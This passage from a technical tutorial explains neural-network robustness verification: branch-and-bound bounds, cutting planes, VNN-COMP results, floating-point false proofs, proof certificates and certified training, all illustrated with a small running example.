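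### Putting the splits into the bounds

In the running example, the verifier could ignore the fact that x1 ≤ x2 in one case and x1 ≥ x2 in the other, because both bounds were positive on the whole square. Usually it needs this information. Consider the function

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0.1

for x between −1 and 2. It equals |x| + 0.1, so it is never below 0.1. In the case where the first neuron is on and the second is off, the function is x + 0.1. If the verifier minimises this over the whole interval, it gets −0.9, and it has no unstable neurons left to split. The bound is wrong by a full unit because it includes points with x < 0, which do not belong to this case.

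With a single input, the verifier could simply shorten the interval. With thousands of inputs, "this neuron is on" cuts the box at an angle, and for a neuron in a later layer the cut is not even flat. β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, handles such constraints during back-substitution. In this example, it subtracts a multiple of x from the bound:

x + 0.1 − βx, with β ≥ 0

Since x ≥ 0 in this case, the subtraction never raises the value for any non-negative β, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the function. With β = 1, the terms in x cancel and the bound is exactly 0.1, even over the whole interval. β-CROWN uses one such multiplier for every split and adjusts it together with the slopes α. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these two sets of parameters.

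### Cutting planes, clipping and learned clauses

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real point satisfies but part of the relaxation violates. In the running example at ε = 0.25, one such inequality is

h2 ≤ x1 − 0.25

When the neuron is off, the new inequality holds because x1 is at least 0.25. When the neuron is on, h2 is x1 − x2, and the inequality holds because x2 is at least 0.25. The triangle relaxation allows h2 to be 0.25 at (0.25, 0.25), but the new inequality allows only 0. The margin is then at least x2 − 0.15, which is at least 0.1, so the verifier can prove the property without splitting.

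α,β-CROWN has two components for cutting planes. GCP-CROWN adds general linear inequalities to the bound propagation, again with a multiplier for each. BICCOS derives inequalities from cases that the verifier has already closed. Suppose that there is no counterexample with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. If a1 and a2 are the variables that are 1 when these neurons are on and 0 when they are off, the verifier can add a1 ≤ a2, which excludes this combination and may tighten the bounds in the remaining cases.

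In 2025 the team added Clip-and-Verify, which, as Kaulen and colleagues report, removes parts of a region that contain no counterexample and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. The running example shows why removing parts of the region helps. At ε = 0.25 the linear bound is

y ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.65

At a counterexample, the right-hand side must be zero or negative. Since x1 is at least 0.25, this requires x2 ≤ 0.35, and since x2 is at least 0.25, it requires x1 ≤ 0.55. The verifier can therefore shrink the square to a rectangle with 12 per cent of its area. In this rectangle, the input of the unstable neuron lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the linear bound on the margin rises to 0.025, which also proves the property without a split. The developers state that Clip-and-Verify can cut both problem size and running time by more than half in one favourable application, networks that certify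 the stability of a controller.

NeuralSAT uses closed cases differently, with a technique from SAT solvers. Suppose it has set neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off and neuron 3 on, and the bounds rule out a counterexample. If this result doesn't depend on the choice for neuron 3, the solver can record the clause "neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is on". From then on, whenever neuron 1 is set on, the SAT engine uses the clause to skip the case where neuron 2 is off, without computing any bounds. The clause excludes the same combination as the inequality a1 ≤ a2, which BICCOS uses to improve the numerical bounds.

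### Choosing what to split

The order of the splits can greatly affect how long verification takes, though it doesn't affect the correctness of the answer. Suppose that splitting on three particular neurons would settle a query, which gives at most eight cases. If the verifier first splits on ten neurons that have no effect on the bound, it has to settle those same cases in each of 1,024 branches, or up to 8,192 cases in total.

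A quick way to choose which neuron to split is to estimate how much each unstable neuron contributes to the error in the bound. The estimate is the size of the neuron's coefficient in the back-substitution times the height of the triangle's upper line at z = 0, which is −ul/(u − l). For h2 in the running example at ε = 0.25, the coefficient has size 1 and the height is 0.25. Their product, 0.25, is exactly how much the split improved the bound, from −0.15 to 0.1. In deeper networks the estimate is only rough, because fixing one neuron also changes the bounds on later ones. A more careful method is to pick a few promising neurons, compute bounds for both halves of each possible split, and keep the best split. Each split then takes longer, which is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of cases enough.

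The verifier can also estimate how much computation it will need before it starts. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attacker who may change at most ε pixels, each to any value. An image of a handwritten digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so for ε = 5 the verifier has to handle many sets at once. Each case consists of a set of pixels and a limit on how many changed pixels may lie outside it.

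For example, if at most four pixels can change, one case might allow at most two of the changed pixels to lie outside the set {1, 3, 7, 8}. If the bound fails, the verifier can replace this set with {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}. Every pair from the original four pixels appears in at least one of these sets, so the three new cases cover every image in the old one. Cases with smaller sets allow fewer images and are easier to prove, but the verifier needs more of them.

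To balance the two, FocusBranch first tries the bound on a sample of cases of different kinds, recording how often it succeeds and how long it takes. It then chooses the plan with the shortest predicted time. If the bound still fails when a case has been reduced to a single set of ε pixels, the program uses integer programming. At ε = 5 it verified 87.2 per cent of the candidate queries on fully connected networks and 85.9 per cent on convolutional ones, while the strongest earlier verifier verified 42.5 and 61.4 per cent. The comparison is between whole programs, so it does not show how much of the gain came from planning.

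### Results of the competition

VNN-COMP is the broadest regular comparison of these tools. The organisers run every entry on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. A correct SAT or UNSAT answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the results. Since 2025 they have given no bonus for speed, so a tool only needs to be fast enough to finish within the time limit.

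The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the maximum scores were 1,600 and 2,400. The 2025 scores below come from the stricter of two evaluations, which allowed no numerical tolerance when checking counterexamples.

| Tool | Score 2025 | Proved / refuted 2025 | Score 2026 | Proved / refuted 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 / 1,082 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 / 1,182 |
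| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 / 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 / 1,018 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 / 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 / 1,055 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 / 998 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 / 354 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 / 963 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 / 946 | 1,055.5 | 878 / 898 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 544 / 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 queries in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, about 94 per cent of that year's regular track. It won about 98 per cent of the available points in both years. In the second 2025 evaluation, which allowed a small tolerance, it scored the full 1,600, so no other tool did better on any benchmark.

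This is a change from a 2024 assessment by König and colleagues at Leiden, which found that no single verifier was best on all local robustness queries. Both findings can be true, because a tool can have the best total on a benchmark and still fail on queries that others solve. α,β-CROWN also combines several methods, which gives it some of the strengths that used to be spread across separate programs.

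α,β-CROWN's lead may come partly from how the competition is run. Its team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and each team chooses its own tool's settings. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, although both competition reports list the same version. The benchmarks and checking rules had changed between the two competitions, and the organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

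Vibecheck, a newcomer, finished second, within 56 solved queries of the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and optimised slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". Its success suggests that a competitive verifier now takes much less time to build than it used to, at least for experts such as Bak, who also co-wrote the competition report.

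SuperSimple, a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen, gives a rough idea of how much case splitting contributes. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while the leading tools proved 139. Some of the difference must come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. But it fell much further behind on proofs than on counterexamples, which is consistent with its lack of splitting, since an attack doesn't need it.

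### What "scales" means

α,β-CROWN's results from 2026 show that the number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, even though people often describe progress in verification by the size of the largest network a tool can handle. The inputs column gives the number of values that a query can vary, and the time limits are averages per query.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
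|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN (road scenes) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 1,029 s | 20 of 21 |
| Collins RUL | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 348 s | 62 of 62 |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

α,β-CROWN solved a larger share of the queries on the road-scene networks than on the CIFAR-100 networks, although the largest road-scene network has about 18 times as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-100 network. The road-scene networks have only five inputs, and the verifier had ten times as long for each query. The percentages also depend on how the designers selected the queries, so they do not measure the effect of each factor separately.

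ACAS Xu has become easy for the best tools. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck all solved every query, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. VGG16 is a much larger network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its benchmark has only 18 queries, with an average limit of 20 minutes each. Some queries allow every pixel to change, but others allow only one, which leaves at most three free inputs, fewer than in ACAS Xu. A single pixel affects only a few neurons in the first layer, so most of that layer is constant. Proving a one-pixel query shows that the tool can load and process a very large network, but it is weak evidence that the tool could prove robustness when the whole image can change.

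The number of unstable neurons matters more, as it did for Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the computation needed for complete verification as exponential in this number. For a fixed network, a larger ε tends to make more neurons unstable.

The Relusplitter benchmark makes this effect visible. Its designers take a network and change stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function that the network computes. A similar change to the running example shows the cost. At ε = 0.25 the first neuron is always on, and throughout the square

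h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 1

This replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones. After splitting on h2, the verifier can still prove the case where h2 is off. When h2 is on, the linear bound drops from 0.1 to −0.15, so the verifier has to split again.

Training also has a large effect and can make comparisons between radii misleading. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on six certifiably trained image classifiers, including the two CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier. They used 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

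| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

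On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for the larger radius had fewer timeouts. Each network was trained for its own radius, so this does not mean that a larger ε makes a given network easier to verify. Training for a larger radius probably keeps more neurons stable while greatly reducing ordinary accuracy.

A verifier's limits can also distort a comparison, as the first two rows show. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but more than twice as many timeouts. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the standard network. The results therefore do not show which network is more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 queries timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

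Ladner and colleagues made a benchmark of 60 queries from these networks, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Because of the rescaling, α,β-CROWN received a score of 100 for solving 38 queries.

Measuring a network's certified accuracy requires queries across a whole test set, so the total time matters as well as the time per query. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen reduce the total time by merging queries. Their verifier, BaVerLy, analyses each ε-ball separately up to an intermediate layer. It then groups balls for which the network performs similar computations, and checks the rest of the network for each group with a single integer program. If the solver finds a possible counterexample, BaVerLy removes the corresponding ball from the group, analyses it alone and continues with the others.

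Merging the balls at the input would not work well, even for handwritten digits. The two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so a box around both would contain a huge number of unrelated images. Groups that are too large also create more unstable neurons, which can add more time than merging saves. BaVerLy therefore learns a suitable group size as it runs. On classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it reduced the average time to verify a set of images from 13 hours to 5.

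## Checking the verifier's verdict

The theorem behind a verifier's bounds applies to a method carried out in exact arithmetic, but the verifier is a large program that rounds its numbers. An UNSAT answer can therefore be false because of a bug or because a rounding error moved a bound past zero. Even if the answer is true for the network file, it may be false for the network in use, or the query may not express what the engineer meant.

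### How rounding changes a sign

Computers store most real numbers only approximately, to about seven significant digits in 32-bit arithmetic and sixteen in 64-bit. The effect is easier to see on an imaginary machine that keeps two digits. At the input (0.87, 0.19), the running example gives

x1 + x2 = 1.06, which the machine stores as 1.1
x1 − x2 = 0.68
exact margin: 1.06 − 0.68 − 0.4 = −0.02
computed margin: 1.1 − 0.68 − 0.4 = 0.02

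The exact network outputs B, but the machine outputs A. At (0.83, 0.21), the exact network outputs A and the machine outputs B, because the machine stores 1.04 as 1.0 and so computes a margin of −0.02 instead of 0.02.

Real processors make the same kind of error on a much smaller scale. At (0.6, 0.2) the exact margin is 0, which counts as a violation, but ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives about 5.6 × 10^−17. A verifier adds thousands of terms in every layer, so its errors can grow much larger. An error larger than the bound's distance from zero is enough to produce a false proof.

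The order of the additions also affects the result. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different results. A GPU and an ordinary processor often group long sums differently, so the same network can give each input slightly different scores on each.

### Wrong answers in the competition

Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that some counterexamples violated the property on the hardware where a tool had found them but not on the machine where the organisers checked them. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier competitions. They published two sets of results. In the strict set, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property exactly when the organisers run it again. The other set allows a tolerance of 0.000001.

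| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict | With tolerance | Proofs counted, strict | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a query, so when one tool returns SAT and another returns UNSAT, they ask for the counterexample. If it passes the check, the UNSAT answer is wrong. If it fails, nothing contradicts the UNSAT answer, which then earns full points. A more lenient check therefore finds more errors, because it accepts more counterexamples and so exposes more false proofs. The table fits this explanation, since each tool's errors rose by exactly as much as its proofs fell, 433 in total.

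Some of those 433 proofs may still be correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the problem and can make a true property false. In the running example with ε = 0.2999999, the smallest margin is 0.0000002, at a corner of the square. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.000001 that corner would count as a counterexample, and a correct verifier would lose 150 points.

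SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433. It samples points, improves the most extreme ones with an optimiser, and returns UNSAT if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so they are test results, and a violation may exist at a point it did not try. Even under strict counting, it received credit for more proofs than PyRAT. NNV also has a mode with only probabilistic guarantees, and Kaulen and colleagues do not report whether that mode produced NNV's 19 errors.

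As a compromise, the 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the precondition exactly but allow a small error in its output. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output misses the required range by at most 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Under these rules, Vibecheck had no wrong or unsupported answers, α,β-CROWN and CORA had 1 each, SobolBox had 2, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94.

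Agate, an unfinished new tool, had 955 incorrect results. The organisers accepted 254 of its proofs and none of its counterexamples, so many of the 955 were probably SAT answers without a valid counterexample. The totals combine such cases with false proofs, and they omit every false proof for which no other tool found a counterexample.

### Hidden counterexamples

Queries with known answers can test a verifier without relying on other tools. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which translates 3-SAT formulas into networks, has 50 queries with counterexamples and 50 without. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built harder queries for *SoundnessBench* by training networks to contain counterexamples that attacks do not find, so any UNSAT answer to such a query is an error.

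For each of these queries, they chose a random point near the edge of the ε-ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training it to resist attacks everywhere else in the ball. New attacks kept undoing earlier progress, so they also trained on the altered inputs from up to 300 earlier rounds. Afterwards they ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample in a ball where an attack succeeded. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. In two networks they examined more closely, a change of less than 0.001 per coordinate was enough, on average, to restore the correct label.

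They tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes and Marabou in two versions. The table lists the kinds of network on which at least one verifier returned a false proof.

| Verifier | Kind of network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 20 | 7 |
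| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 20 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh activation | 18 | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 20 | 19 |

The pooling errors all came from one bug in the library auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and replaces the pixels in it with their average. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong, and the library gave no warning. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use auto_LiRPA, so comparing their answers would often have shown them agreeing on a wrong one. The developers have since fixed the bug.

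Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, but its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every query in a vision-transformer benchmark from which the designers had removed the known counterexamples. No other tool could refute these results, and the organisers learned only later that they were unsound.

No verifier returned a false proof for any of the 137 hidden counterexamples in ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, the kind developers test most. This is reassuring, but a verifier can also avoid false proofs by returning no verdict. PyRAT, for example, made no errors but found none of the hidden counterexamples.

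### Rounding outwards

A verifier can keep its bounds valid through directed rounding, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. On the two-digit machine, it would store the sum 1.06 as the interval from 1.0 to 1.1. The margin at (0.87, 0.19) then lies between −0.08 and 0.02. This interval contains the exact value, −0.02, and because its lower end is negative, the verifier cannot report a proof. Directed rounding widens the interval, and it takes more computing time if the processor has to keep switching its rounding mode.

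In their July 2026 workshop paper *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot note that few verifiers round outwards. PyRAT does on ordinary processors, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that gives no control over rounding. Integer programming solvers such as Gurobi do not round outwards either.

In one test, several verifiers ran on nine ReLU queries known to have counterexamples (SAT), without the attacks that normally find counterexamples first. α,β-CROWN's default branch and bound wrongly reported that no counterexample existed (UNSAT) for two queries when run on a CPU, and for one of those two when run on a GPU. PyRAT's GPU version was wrong on both of those queries. PyRAT's directed-rounding version made no errors but answered only one query within five minutes.

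Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, although they did not isolate the cause. The benchmark is certainly sensitive to rounding. A counterexample must have every input at exactly 0 or 1, because any other value makes an output positive when the query requires it to be at most zero. A bound that is even slightly too high can exclude such a point. In the competition, with attacks and integer programming switched on, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had answered the whole benchmark correctly.

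Their own solver, JET, uses directed rounding on a GPU. It found counterexamples for two of the nine queries and timed out on the other seven. It made no errors, but it also returned no proofs, so these queries could not have shown whether it produces false ones.

### Certificates for UNSAT

Another way to guard against bugs would be to verify the verifier itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers this nearly infeasible, because a mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms. It is easier to have the verifier produce a certificate for each UNSAT answer and to check that certificate with a small separate program, the proof checker.

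The running example at ε = 0.25 needs only a short certificate. It splits on h2 and lists the bounds to add in each case to reach a contradiction.

| Case | A counterexample needs | Add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0.4 | x1 ≥ 0.25 and x2 ≥ 0.25, once each | 0.5 ≤ 0.4 |
| h2 on | 2x2 ≤ 0.4 | x2 ≥ 0.25, twice | 0.5 ≤ 0.4 |

The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found these multipliers. The checker only multiplies, adds and confirms that the result is impossible. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

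Marabou's certificates generalise this. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes each one as a tree with the same splits as the verifier's search. At each end point, or leaf, the linear constraints are equations Ax = 0 and bounds on every variable. The certificate supplies a vector w that makes wᵀAx negative for every x within the bounds. Since the equations require wᵀAx to be 0, no solution exists.

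The certificate records nonlinear steps in the search as lemmas, such as using an upper bound on a ReLU's input to limit its output. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query. It then visits every branch and checks that each lemma follows one of a few permitted rules. If a leaf fails, the user gets a warning. The answer may still be correct, because sometimes only the proof is flawed. A slower solver that produces its own proofs can supply a replacement proof for that leaf.

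The size of a proof depends mostly on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. On property 1 of ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 neurons each, Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits per network. Storing one vector for each leaf, with one 8-byte number for each of about 300 equations, would take roughly 90 megabytes, not counting lemmas. Researchers are working on making the proofs smaller, as in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025).

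Checking also takes time, and the amount depends on the arithmetic the checker uses. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors of its own. Researchers wrote a second checker in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving them correct. This checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower.

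Most proofs from the leading tools still come without certificates. In Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison, Marabou produces certificates but α,β-CROWN does not. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), by NeuralSAT's developers Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, addresses this problem. Their work matters because NeuralSAT is much closer than Marabou to the tools that win competitions. The organisers of the 2025 and 2026 competitions describe requiring certificates for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal.

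### The network in use

Even a certificate checked in exact arithmetic applies only to the network in the ONNX file, with its weights treated as exact numbers. Engineers usually train a network in another format and convert it for the verifier, and the ONNX file cannot be converted back to the original. Cordeiro and colleagues object that most papers assume the guarantee carries over.

Rounding in the deployed network is one reason a verifier's proof may not hold for it. At (0.83, 0.21) the exact margin is 0.02, so a proof that covers this point can be correct while the two-digit machine still chooses the wrong label. Directed rounding in the verifier does not help, because it protects only the verifier's own calculations. The proof would also have to allow for every rounding error the deployed network can make, and these errors depend on the order of its operations. The ONNX format does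 not fix that order, and the software that runs the network may also merge layers or choose between several algorithms for the same convolution.

Cordeiro and colleagues cite two results showing that the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic can matter. Jia and Rinard wrote a search program that finds floating-point counterexamples to properties proved for real numbers. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Both groups looked for the discrepancy deliberately, so their results show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often ordinary networks fail this way.

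Quantisation makes larger changes. Engineers often store a network's numbers as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. Suppose that a coarse scheme allows only multiples of 0.25 in the running example. The constant 0.4 then becomes 0.5, and the largest radius at which the label holds drops from 0.3 to 0.25. A proof for the original network at ε = 0.28 would be correct, but the quantised network gives the point (0.22, 0.22) a margin of −0.06. Verifying the quantised network itself solves this problem but requires methods for integers. One could also verify the program code that runs the network, but general software verifiers work poorly on code of this size and complexity.

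The proof also doesn't cover processing before the first layer. A camera system may first crop, resize and rescale a photograph, and an ε-ball around the processed image differs from one around the photograph. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study by Cidon and colleagues in which accuracy differed by 6 per cent across the whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

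### The wrong query

The last source of error is translating the intended property into the solver's query. An engineer negating the property by hand might write "and" for "or", for example. Mistakes in the precondition can be harder to notice. If the engineer swaps the two bounds on x1 in the running example, the file requires x1 to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. No input satisfies this, so the verifier correctly returns UNSAT at once, whatever the network computes.

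Units cause similar trouble. Many image networks expect pixel values divided by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the original image becomes 32/255 in the network's input. An engineer who writes 8/255 into the query gets a valid proof for a quarter of the intended radius.

The tools can also read the same file differently, because VNN-LIB 1.0 had no official grammar. Version 2.0 comes with ready-made parsers, but Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 some tools still fell back on the old files when they encountered something they did not support.

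CAISAR and Vehicle are languages designed to remove much of the manual work. The user writes the property once, with "for all" and named datasets, and a compiler generates the queries. Vehicle also checks the sizes of inputs and outputs before verification starts. It lets the user include the conversion from real-world quantities to the network's inputs, which concerns the embedding gap. Neither language can check whether 8/255 was the radius the user wanted.

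Two quick tests catch many of these mistakes. The first is to delete the output constraint from the query. The verifier should then return SAT, because some input must satisfy the precondition. The second is to run the full query at a radius where the network is known to fail, such as ε = 0.35 in the running example, which should also return SAT. A file with swapped bounds would fail both tests.

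## Retraining or sampling when the proof fails

When a verifier returns "unknown", an engineer can give it more time, try a smaller ε, train a network that is easier to verify, or settle for a statistical guarantee.

Giving the verifier more time often doesn't help if the network wasn't trained for verification. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tested five networks produced by adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify training images correctly after an attack has altered them. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness on any of the first ten images for any of the networks. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 failed on 72 per cent of the test images, so many of the unproved properties are probably true.

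Networks trained for verification are much easier to verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the time limit for verifying such networks on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. Total verification time for one training method fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the ranking of the best networks stayed the same.

A smaller ε also makes proofs easier, but it weakens the claim. In the running example, interval bounds fail at ε = 0.25 and succeed at ε = 0.14. If the engineer chose 0.25 because sensor noise can reach that level, a proof at 0.14 does not cover noise above 0.14.

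### Training on the worst case inside the bounds

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. With two classes and a margin y, the usual loss is

log(1 + e^(−y))

Certified training replaces y with a lower bound on the margin over the whole ε-ball. If training makes this bound positive, the network is provably robust over that ball. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that interval bound propagation works well for certified training. The table shows three versions of the loss for the running example at ε = 0.25.

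| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre (ordinary training) | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| At the worst point in the square | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Interval lower bound (certified training) | −0.4 | 0.91 |

Nobody can quickly compute the true worst-case loss for a large network, but it is at least the adversarial training loss and at most the interval loss. The adversarial training loss can be too low because it uses the worst point that an attack finds, which may not be the worst one.

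To see what the interval loss does to a network, suppose that training can change only the weight c with which h2 counts towards the score of B. The margin is then

y = h1 − c·h2 − 0.4

and the interval bound at ε = 0.25 is 0.1 − 0.5c. Any c below 0.2 gives a proof. Ordinary training on the point (0.5, 0.5) has no reason to change c, because h2 is 0 there, but the interval loss pushes c down from its present value of 1.

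This can reduce accuracy elsewhere. If B is the correct class at (1, 0), where h1 and h2 are both 1, the network labels that point correctly only if c is above 0.6. No value of c gives both the interval proof and the correct label at (1, 0). The original network, with c = 1, was robust at ε = 0.25 and would also have labelled (1, 0) correctly, so the loss of accuracy is due entirely to the loose bound. A real network has many more weights to adjust, but retraining it to pass the proof creates the same pressure to give up accuracy.

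At the start of training, the intervals are so wide that the network can hardly learn from them. Programs therefore begin with ε = 0 and raise it slowly. This phase took hundreds of passes through the training data in the original method, and later work shortened it by choosing better starting weights.

### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Newer methods relax the interval loss so that the network loses less accuracy. SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, first uses an attack to find a bad point in the ε-ball. It then computes interval bounds only for a small box near that point. In the running example at ε = 0.25, suppose that the attack lands on the corner (0.25, 0.25) and the small box has a radius of 0.1. To keep the box inside the square, SABR centres it on (0.35, 0.35), so both inputs lie between 0.25 and 0.45. The interval bound on the margin is then

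0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.1

and the loss is 0.74, between the attack's 0.64 and the full interval loss of 0.91.

MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues in 2024, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

The α here has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN. With α = 0.5 the result in the example is 0.78.

These losses are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. An attack can miss the worst region, and SABR's small box then misses it too. The final guarantee is still sound because it comes from running a verifier on the finished network, so training only has to produce a network that the verifier can prove robust.

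AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes the attack part of the training loss. It first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains the final network, the "student", to give altered images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. The interval loss keeps the student's robustness provable. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margin, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger one. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother.

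The best weight α depends strongly on the radius. For CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues used α = 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, lowering α raised ordinary accuracy throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

Engineers can also train networks towards properties other than local robustness. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes a hyper-rectangle of inputs, which need not surround any training example, and a logical formula about the outputs. The method turns the formula into a penalty. In one of its logics, every statement gets a truth value between 0 and 1, "and" takes the smaller value, and "or" takes the larger. If a collision-avoidance network must choose any advisory except "clear of conflict", the truth value of that requirement is the largest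 of four values, one for each of the other advisories. An attack searches the hyper-rectangle for the point with the highest penalty, and training reduces the penalty there. The attack can miss the worst point, so a verifier must still check the trained network to prove that the property holds.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with looser interval bounds. They cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

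Unlike interval bounds, CROWN's bounds can jump, because its usual rule for an unstable neuron switches the slope of the lower line from 0 to 1 as u passes −l. If l = −1, the lower bound on the neuron's output is 0 when u = 0.99 and −1 when u = 1.01. A tiny change to a weight can therefore change the loss a lot, which is bad for an optimiser that improves weights in small steps.

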